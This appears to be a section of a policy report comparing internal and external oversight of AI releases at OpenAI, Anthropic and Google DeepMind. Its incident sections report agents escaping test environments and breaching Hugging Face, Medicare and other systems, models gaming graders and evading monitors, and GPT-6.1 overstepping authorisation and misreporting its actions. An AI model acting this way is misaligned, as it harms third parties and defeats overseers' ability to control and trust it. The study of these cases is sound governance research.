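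According to the Delaware attorney general's statement, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board and can require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would permit the release. Kolter may attend meetings of the corporation's board but does not sit on it.

These promises come close to government-imposed self-regulation, and they are stronger than a policy that the company can rewrite by itself. But a director's reasons are hard to verify. A director who wants to release a model before a competitor can argue that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead, and may sincerely believe it. An attorney general would need minutes or a witness to show that the director was motivated by revenue. At first, the same people, apart from Kolter, sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves.

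### Anthropic's executives decide, then tell the board

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, centres on a Risk Report. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. They ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and usually consult trusted outsiders too. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.

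In October 2024, Anthropic appointed its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as its Responsible Scaling Officer. He understood the company's models well, but as a co-founder he also had a financial interest in selling them.

After approving a report, the two executives send it, their decision and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of trustees. The board and the Trust have to give explicit approval only if a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision. Such an analysis argues that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create. Any company in a race can make that argument, so it is sensible to require further approval when the executives rely on it. But the policy does not assign anyone to decide whether the argument played a major role, so in practice this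 depends on how the executives who want to proceed describe their own reasons.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with every model. If it releases a model between reports, it has to publish a separate risk analysis only if it judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the reports add to system cards an assessment of the overall level of risk and the company's reasons for continuing. Anthropic can therefore state publicly that the industry's risks are unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

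The public version of the report omits some material, but Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, so an engineer among them can read all of the reasoning before challenging it. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one director must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

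Outside review is compulsory only when the Trust asks for it, or when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions hide information that matters for judging the risk. The outside reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment, so the review will normally start after the executives have decided. Anthropic says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

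### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust's main power is to choose directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which Anthropic became a public benefit corporation and gave the Trust a special class of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, says that in the latest version the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company belonging to the seven co-founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

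According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's arrangements insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* explains that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The reporter Cory Weinberg, citing an unnamed source, writes that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, receive no shares and often attend board meetings. Even without shares, a trustee who wants to keep the position has some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

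The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It would have to elect directors willing to do so. If the trustees learned that Anthropic planned to release a worrying model in a few days, they could advise against it, ask for an outside review or start replacing directors. They could block the release themselves only if it depended on a marginal risk analysis. The Trust is better suited to changing how the company behaves over several years than to stopping a particular release.

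The trustees' expertise fits that slower role. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026, alongside Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Cuéllar is a former judge who has worked on immigration, criminal justice and public health, according to Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds can tell whether an executive is avoiding a question, but they will usually need help to judge whether a test for sabotage was any good. Since April 2026 they have been able to request that help from an outside reviewer and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic,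 2026).

Mowshowitz also claims that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he has read the filing correctly, the Trust is only partly external, even though the trustees are independent of the share price.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, names the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The July policy gives this committee no separate role in approving a Risk Report.

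### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a public company with no trust or foundation above it. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff test models for signs that they are approaching a dangerous level of ability. If a model reaches such a level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A suitable internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release.

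Google DeepMind has named three review bodies. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks from very capable systems. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim has co-chaired, reviews projects more broadly against Google's AI principles. Google's Trust and Compliance Council covers Google as a whole.

The framework does not rank these councils, so an outsider cannot tell whether an objection from Legg's council alone would stop a release, or whether another council could accept the same safety case. Google publishes model cards and has reported how some leading models performed in tests under the framework, but it does not publish the councils' minutes or votes. The framework does not give Alphabet's directors the power to block a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

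### The company bodies compared

| Body | Appointment | Pay | Access to information | Power to stop work | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Employees | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Recommends; leadership decides | System cards; April 2025 framework did not name the members |
| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Non-employee directors; framework does not cover fees | Oversees major releases and can ask leadership for information | Can delay or halt a release | No routine publication of its decisions |
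| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Employee | Full Risk Report and comments | Decides jointly with the chief executive | Redacted Risk Report every three to six months |
| Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, consulting Anthropic | Reportedly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year; no shares | Regular briefings; Risk Reports after executives approve them | Must approve some reports; elects most directors | Can request a public or private outside review |
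| Google DeepMind's councils | Google and Google DeepMind | Employees | Test results and safety cases | Must accept a safety case before general release | Model cards and some test reports; no minutes |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest written power to stop a particular model. Anthropic promises to publish more, and its trustees hold no shares that would gain value from a successful launch. Google DeepMind's councils may be as strict, but their published rules give outsiders the least to check.

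The companies also differ in who can change the rules. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic must publish them by the day they take effect. Anthropic issued five new versions between February and July 2026. At OpenAI, the legal department manages changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. The company presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight" rather than for a vote, and can publish them up to 30 days after the update.

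### When a company reviews its own critics

A publication review controls what outsiders learn, though it has no authority over models. In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with Google colleagues and University of Washington academics. They argued that very large language models, of the kind Google was building, use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text and can mislead readers with fluent prose.

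Google told Gebru and her co-authors to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Jeff Dean, who ran the research division, said they had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline instead of two weeks ahead, and that the paper ignored relevant research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and set conditions for staying at the company. Google treated her message as a resignation, but she said the company had fired her.

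The paper passed peer review at an academic conference, which published it in March 2021. Dean's criticisms may still have been right, since good papers often omit relevant work, but authors at a university could have answered them and published anyway. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics that year and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light.

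An AI company has good reason to check papers before publication, since a paper might disclose a customer's data or a method for making a weapon. But the same check lets the company suppress evidence that its products are harmful. To guard against this, a company could refuse publication only for a listed hazard or a legal duty of confidence, give authors its reasons in writing, and let a researcher from another division hear appeals.

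### Advisory boards at Google and Axon

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April, before it had met. Its eight members were to meet four times that year. One member withdrew, and more than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration.

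The dispute over Google's council was about who should be a member, and it ended before anyone could see how much influence members would have. The council had no authority over products. Google had chosen every member, so critics could treat each choice as a statement of the company's values. If an outside body had nominated some of the members, employees might still have objected, but Google could not have ended the dispute simply by cancelling its own invitation.

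Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, had an ethics board from 2018. In 2019, the company followed the board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. In May 2022, the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, later that month, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned on 6 June, and Axon paused the project.

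Axon eventually followed the board's advice on both face recognition and drones. It accepted the advice on face recognition through the normal process. On drones, Smith went ahead after the board had voted against a more modest plan, and he paused only after most of its members had publicly resigned. Members can apply that pressure only once, because they have no influence over later products after they resign.

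Advisory boards remain popular because they bring in expertise without taking power from executives. In December 2025, OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cybersecurity practitioners (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). The council may well improve the company's defences, but it will have no vote on releases unless OpenAI gives it more authority.

### Questions to settle before choosing the members

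*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, identifies five design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. Google's council failed because of its membership, before the other four choices could matter. Axon's board had experienced members and a clear question to answer, but its vote did not bind the company.

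The choices a company makes in setting up a review board affect each other. If the company promises to obey the board, the board needs enough information and staff to avoid bad decisions, and the company has more reason to pick agreeable members. A board outside the company, such as a separate non-profit, is harder to dissolve but may learn about a product later than employees do. Members need to be paid if they are to read hundreds of pages of test results, but this gives them income to lose if they are removed.

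Schuett and his co-authors offer a set of options but do not measure which boards work. Too few companies have had serious boards to allow a comparison, and those companies rarely publish disagreements. Still, the cases suggest that the founding documents should cover what happens after the board votes against a proposal. For example, a company could promise to wait 30 days before proceeding and to publish the board's reasons and its own reply. That would have given Axon's board members an option other than silence or resignation.

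### Internal auditors

Schuett makes a different proposal in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). Banks and other large firms often divide work on risk among three groups. The staff who run a business manage its risks, specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge those staff, and internal auditors check the work of both groups. The auditors report to the board of directors so that the chief executive cannot easily suppress their findings.

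Auditors at an AI developer could compare the published risk assessment for a model released six months earlier with the original test records. They might find that staff had left out a bad result, or that a promised safeguard was not running on launch day. They would not need to decide whether the model should have been released. Schuett argues that such a team could find weak practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers.

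Schuett also accepts that auditors slow things down, that senior managers can capture them, and that they help only if they are good enough to recognise a weak practice. His auditors report to the directors, whereas Braithwaite's report to a regulator, so Schuett's proposal works only if the directors want to know about weak practices.

The European Union's code of practice, completed in July 2025, divides responsibility in a similar way. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring risk, and for assuring the directors that the system for handling risk works. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework provides for legal and compliance reviews and a yearly assessment of the framework, but it does not mention an internal audit team for safety decisions.

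Anthropic promises regular internal reviews and, about once a year, a third-party review. Its policy limits the third-party review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer can confirm that 200 employees received a Risk Report without considering whether the report's argument is sound. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines who could carry out such reviews and how much they should publish. Homewood and colleagues expect the reviews to improve compliance but warn of security risks and extra costs. A compliance review would probably not have caught the board that approved GAO's fake medical device, but it is still worth having, because a company that skips its own procedure has probably not followed the rest of its policy carefully either.

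### What a university committee has that a company's does not

No American or European rule sets a minimum size for the group that reviews an AI model's release or requires it to include outsiders, as NIH's guidelines do for biosafety committees. A company could give the job to three executives and still comply with its own framework. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust do include people who are not employees, but both rank above the staff who first review the test results, and no outsider has to take part in that first discussion.

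One objection to an outside member is that test results can reveal trade secrets and dangerous methods. A non-disclosure agreement could address this, as it can for university review committees. A single outsider would probably lose most votes, but could ask why the company had changed a test since the previous model. Employees would then have to answer someone whose career did not depend on the launch.

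Company reviewers have much more time for each review than a biosafety committee that discusses a dozen projects in one meeting. A developer releases only a few major models a year and can spend weeks reviewing each one, and its specialists can run another test if a result looks odd. University committees almost never repeat an applicant's experiment.

Biosafety committees also work under much less commercial pressure. If one postpones a decision, a virologist loses a month. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise revenue by 10 per cent, each week of delay would cost the company nearly $130 million. Everyone on an internal release group knows the approximate figure, and at a company where employees hold shares, they also have a personal financial stake in the release.

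## What internal review at AI developers has stopped, changed and missed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have written rules on who may hold back a model. In a few of the decisions that have become public since 2022, OpenAI or Anthropic went ahead without its reviewers or despite their doubts. In 2026 both companies also stopped some of their work, usually because something had already gone wrong.

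### Launches that got ahead of the reviewers

Microsoft and OpenAI once shared a safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the trial had used an OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand. By Kokotajlo's account, the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it learned of the trial.

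The board had no chance to refuse the trial because nobody had brought it to them. The evidence is fairly good, because Microsoft first denied the embarrassing part and then confirmed it.

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers said before release that an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it on 25 April. The update flattered people and encouraged their anger and bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later, after users had complained, and admitted in early May that releasing it had been the wrong decision.

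OpenAI had no test for flattery, so the testers had only their impressions to weigh against good scores. The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block future launches, even without numbers to prove them. ChatGPT users could see the flattery for themselves, but the public knows about the testers' doubts only because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

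From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop developing more powerful models temporarily if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Its main argument was that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

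Anthropic now publishes its goals in a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which covers security, safeguards, policy and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). Missing one of these goals would be embarrassing but would not stop a training run.

The argument about competitors is reasonable for a pause that might last years but weaker for one of a few weeks, which Anthropic managed for part of its work that same summer. Anthropic gives competition as its reason for dropping the pledge, but that is also when the pledge was most useful, since a company with no rivals would hardly need to promise in advance that it would stop. Still, a pledge that executives expect to break is worth little, and outsiders are better off knowing that they expect to break it. Anyone can verify the change by comparing the two texts, but Anthropic never said that the old pledge had forced it to pause,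 so nobody can tell whether the company would have kept it.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Testing an AI model can itself cause harm, because staff have to run the model to find out what it can do. A university committee reviews an experiment on paper, so its review cannot release a virus. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. Software agents based on the models left the test environment and, looking for answers to the test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

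OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the agents' messages and decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's report adds that the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the messages meant. They had the immediate faults repaired, and the tests resumed.

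The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI began its own investigation after another alert on 19 July, 22 days after the one its staff had set aside. Staff connected the activity to the Hugging Face breach the next day, and OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

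OpenAI already had automated monitors that checked a model's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. It used them mostly on training runs and everyday internal use, which it considered the riskiest work, and not on these tests. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the comparison favours the present system. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted on the one raised on 27 June.

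The new procedure deals with that weakness better than adding monitors would. Staff are now expected to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Previously, work could continue until somebody found a reason to stop it.

The procedure was soon tested, on 20 September, when an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Staff acted far faster than in the summer, but if the alert counted as severe, they should have paused the run roughly two hours sooner.

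Outsiders can check more of the Hugging Face case than of most others, because Hugging Face has its own records and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research separately investigated the agents' behaviour.

### What Anthropic caught in training and missed in testing

Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed this on 30 July. The tests ran in another company's environment, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake.

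The earliest of these incidents took place in April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argues that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The letter comes from a critic, but its dates come from Anthropic. The company has since admitted a more basic failure, writing that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

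Yet Anthropic's staff had reviewed the training of the same generation of models quite strictly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how, in February, staff noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to please whoever graded its work. It addressed notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff discarded three days of training, changed the practice tasks and continued from an earlier copy of the model.

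By spring, Anthropic was producing new practice tasks faster than its staff could check them. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments, and returned those to use only after repairing them. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed an automated warning as a false alarm, and a faulty environment stayed in use longer than it should have.

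The February and April decisions changed the work before anyone outside the company was harmed, though Anthropic is the only source for them. Anthropic also ran a kind of experiment that research on ethics committees lacks. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and in simulations the trained model attacked systems outside its test and tried to evade safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several models that Anthropic has released behaved as badly. This is decent evidence that removing faulty environments prevents some harm, but it does not show how much, because the faults were far more concentrated than in a normal training run.

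Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. Anthropic says it overlooked tests in this effort, especially those run by other companies. The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it checked only a sample of the records afterwards. OpenAI's monitoring had much the same gap, and both companies had lowered the safeguards so that the tests would reveal a model's full ability.

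In another, longer lapse, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in the Risk Report it published on 14 August, and The Next Web covered it in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders would have had almost no other way of discovering the lapse, so the duty to publish a report did some good, though the disclosure came four months after the lapse ended.

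### Pauses and what prompted them

Both companies paused parts of their work in 2026. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Work that stopped | What came before | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to training environments, April | Faults found by its own staff and monitors | After about a month |
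| OpenAI: research runs in which its best models could execute code or use internet tools, July | Hugging Face breach | Case by case |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face breach | After two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Hugging Face breach and test results for a new model, Astra | 28 August |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Breaches of three organisations | By 31 August |
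| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | The same breaches | Mostly by 31 August |
| OpenAI: internal work with Astra that fell short of new security controls, 7 August | Astra's test results | As each project met the controls |
| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, September | The training run that reached the internet | 1 October |

Six of the eight stops followed an incident, so the timing of the review depended on the incident. The stops were still substantive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new standards caused great cost and delay, and puts the computing power needed for monitoring at about 20 per cent of the amount being monitored.

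During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found ways to escape to the live internet, and OpenAI closed those routes before it resumed training. It is unclear how long OpenAI would have kept training paused if the repairs had taken months.

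OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, but the public did not learn of it until 23 October, when the company published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives both dates. Outsiders cannot see whether a company's computers are training a model, so for three weeks they could not have known that the pause had ended.

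### Releasing Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI followed its written rules more closely with Astra, which it later sold as GPT-6 Astra. On the evening of 6 August 2026, the company concluded from its tests and experts' assessments that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity ability. At that level, a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding the next day, along with a pause in internal work that lacked stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing down a model specifically over cyber risk.

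A threshold in the framework OpenAI wrote in 2023 prompted the decision before Astra had hurt anybody. Astra played no part in the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI made the decision 16 days after admitting responsibility for that breach, when carelessness would have had unusually serious consequences for the company. It is hard to say how strictly OpenAI would have read the same test results if the breach had not been so recent.

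On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and argued that its safeguards were now good enough. OpenAI released it two days later. Review had changed the product by then. Staff had trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, so it refused 91.5 per cent in one set of tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Its announcements do not name the people who decided or record any disagreement among them.

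OpenAI disclosed a weak point in its safety case for Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, says that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to. Those monitors were one of the main protections OpenAI had added since July. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because other tests indicated that Astra was less inclined than Sol to break rules. In one of them, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of trials and Astra in none.

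Mint reports, however, that Britain's AI Security Institute found in its own simulations that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers. Both results can be right, since the tests put the models in different situations. But a company that had run only the institute's test would have found it much harder to call Astra its best-behaved model.

### Shelving GPT-6.1

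On 28 September, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade planned for release in October, after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and did not always describe its actions truthfully. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

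This is the clearest known case of a developer refusing to release a finished model because of its own reviewers' findings. The decision came eight days after the September training incident, but no accident involving GPT-6.1 preceded it. It also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update, because the reviewers objected to the model's conduct rather than to dangerous capabilities. According to Jain, the company faced a trade-off because the new model gave up less easily on hard tasks, which users want, but was also more willing to overstep.

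The refusal probably cost less than it would have for an entirely new product, because GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than a month and OpenAI could keep selling it. Withholding a model while a competitor was selling something better would be more impressive.

In July 2025, Sam Altman also delayed the release of an OpenAI model that anyone would be able to download, though no incident had been reported. He said the company needed time for more safety tests. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) notes that this was the second delay. The caution made sense because a company can withdraw an update to ChatGPT but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. OpenAI released the model in August 2025.

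### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

On 18 June 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models gained access to non-public statistics in a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August, while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face breach. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, by emailing a publicly listed address (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). OpenAI says the model did not reach any personal health records.

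Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling people, but had learned that it is better to tell them early, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not written.

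Checking the facts first would justify a few days' delay, but the portal's owner needed to know about the weakness, and OpenAI could have reported it before understanding why its model had acted as it did. OpenAI also published detailed accounts of other matters in the meantime. Its 1 September post arguing for Astra's release does not mention the Medicare access, which it already knew about.

Internal review worked at first, as staff went looking and found something nobody had reported. It failed at disclosure, because the person who most needed the finding worked elsewhere and OpenAI decided for itself whom to tell and when. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show the government in Canberra was slow too.

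OpenAI is still checking tests back to November 2025. It has about 50 petabytes of data to get through, and the search costs more than $500,000 a day. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. That count may well rise because the company is looking harder, even if its models have not behaved any worse.

### The decisions nobody hears about

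Nearly all these cases come from two companies, and most of the accounts are the companies' own. None involves Google DeepMind's councils, perhaps because the councils have stopped nothing, because they stop things early and quietly, or because nobody has told a reporter about their decisions.

A company's quiet refusal, like a biosafety officer's informal advice, leaves little or no public trace. Companies choose which refusals to announce. Anthropic described its strict February and April reviews in a post a month after it had disclosed the breaches, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful. Failures become public in a less orderly way. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its records, and OpenAI found the Medicare access while investigating something else.

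The public record can make a company with worse internal review look better than one with better review. Suppose reviewers at one company stop 18 dangerous plans in a year and miss 2, both of which harm somebody who complains. The company never discusses internal decisions, so outsiders count two failures and no successes. Reviewers at a second company stop 2 dangerous plans and miss 18. That company publishes a post about each plan it stopped, and only one of the 18 failures becomes public, so outsiders count two successes and one failure.

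The cases therefore cannot show how often internal review works. They are better evidence of how it fails, because companies rarely make up failures that embarrass them. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people more than once saw a warning and explained it away, and the companies monitored least in the tests where they had switched safeguards off.

External review helps only to the extent that reviewers may report what they find. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, in The Straits Times, describes weaknesses that METR and Redwood found after OpenAI gave access to one researcher from each group. OpenAI received 61 pages from them, while the public received a broad summary that the company could redact. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes.

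It would take little effort for OpenAI to make the GPT-6.1 decision much easier to check. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the original report did not identify those evaluations. If OpenAI named them and published both models' scores, other researchers could see how far the model fell short of the standard and whether the next model released meets it.

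## Government and third-party oversight of AI developers

Outside oversight of AI has many gaps because each law or agreement gives outsiders only some of the powers they might want, such as demanding documents, entering the premises, testing a model, auditing the company's procedures, fining the company or taking its product off the market. California, for example, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, so it did not have to name the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a developer to get approval before a training run, whereas the ITPRB must review certain virus experiments before a federal agency can pay for them.

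### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish their safety frameworks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but the public does not see these.

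Under California's SB 53, a developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own published framework. This resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that Braithwaite's regulator could send weak rules back, and no regulator in California can. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but it gave the state no power to object.

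The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the earlier example, delaying a new model by a week cost Anthropic nearly $130 million, so the maximum penalty for a violation equals the cost of about 80 minutes of delay. The law must therefore rely mostly on embarrassment and on whistleblowers, whom it protects.

California's SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a usual deadline of 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to handle the reports. Both deadlines are much shorter than the twelve weeks OpenAI took to tell Australia that a model had got into a Medicare portal. But California's definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers a model that deceives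 its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in that exposes some statistics and injures nobody might therefore not have to be reported under SB 53.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has much stronger powers under the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk (roughly, risk to society as a whole) if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

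Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains how its AI Office can escalate a case:

1. Under Article 91, it asks the developer for documents and other information that show compliance. Each request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for misleading answers.
2. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The Act also allows this when a panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk. The office can appoint outside experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
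3. It can order the developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Ignoring a request or obstructing an evaluation is enough.

Officials can also inspect premises and interview people there, but Mondaq describes this power only for AI systems (finished products such as chatbots), not for the models they run on.

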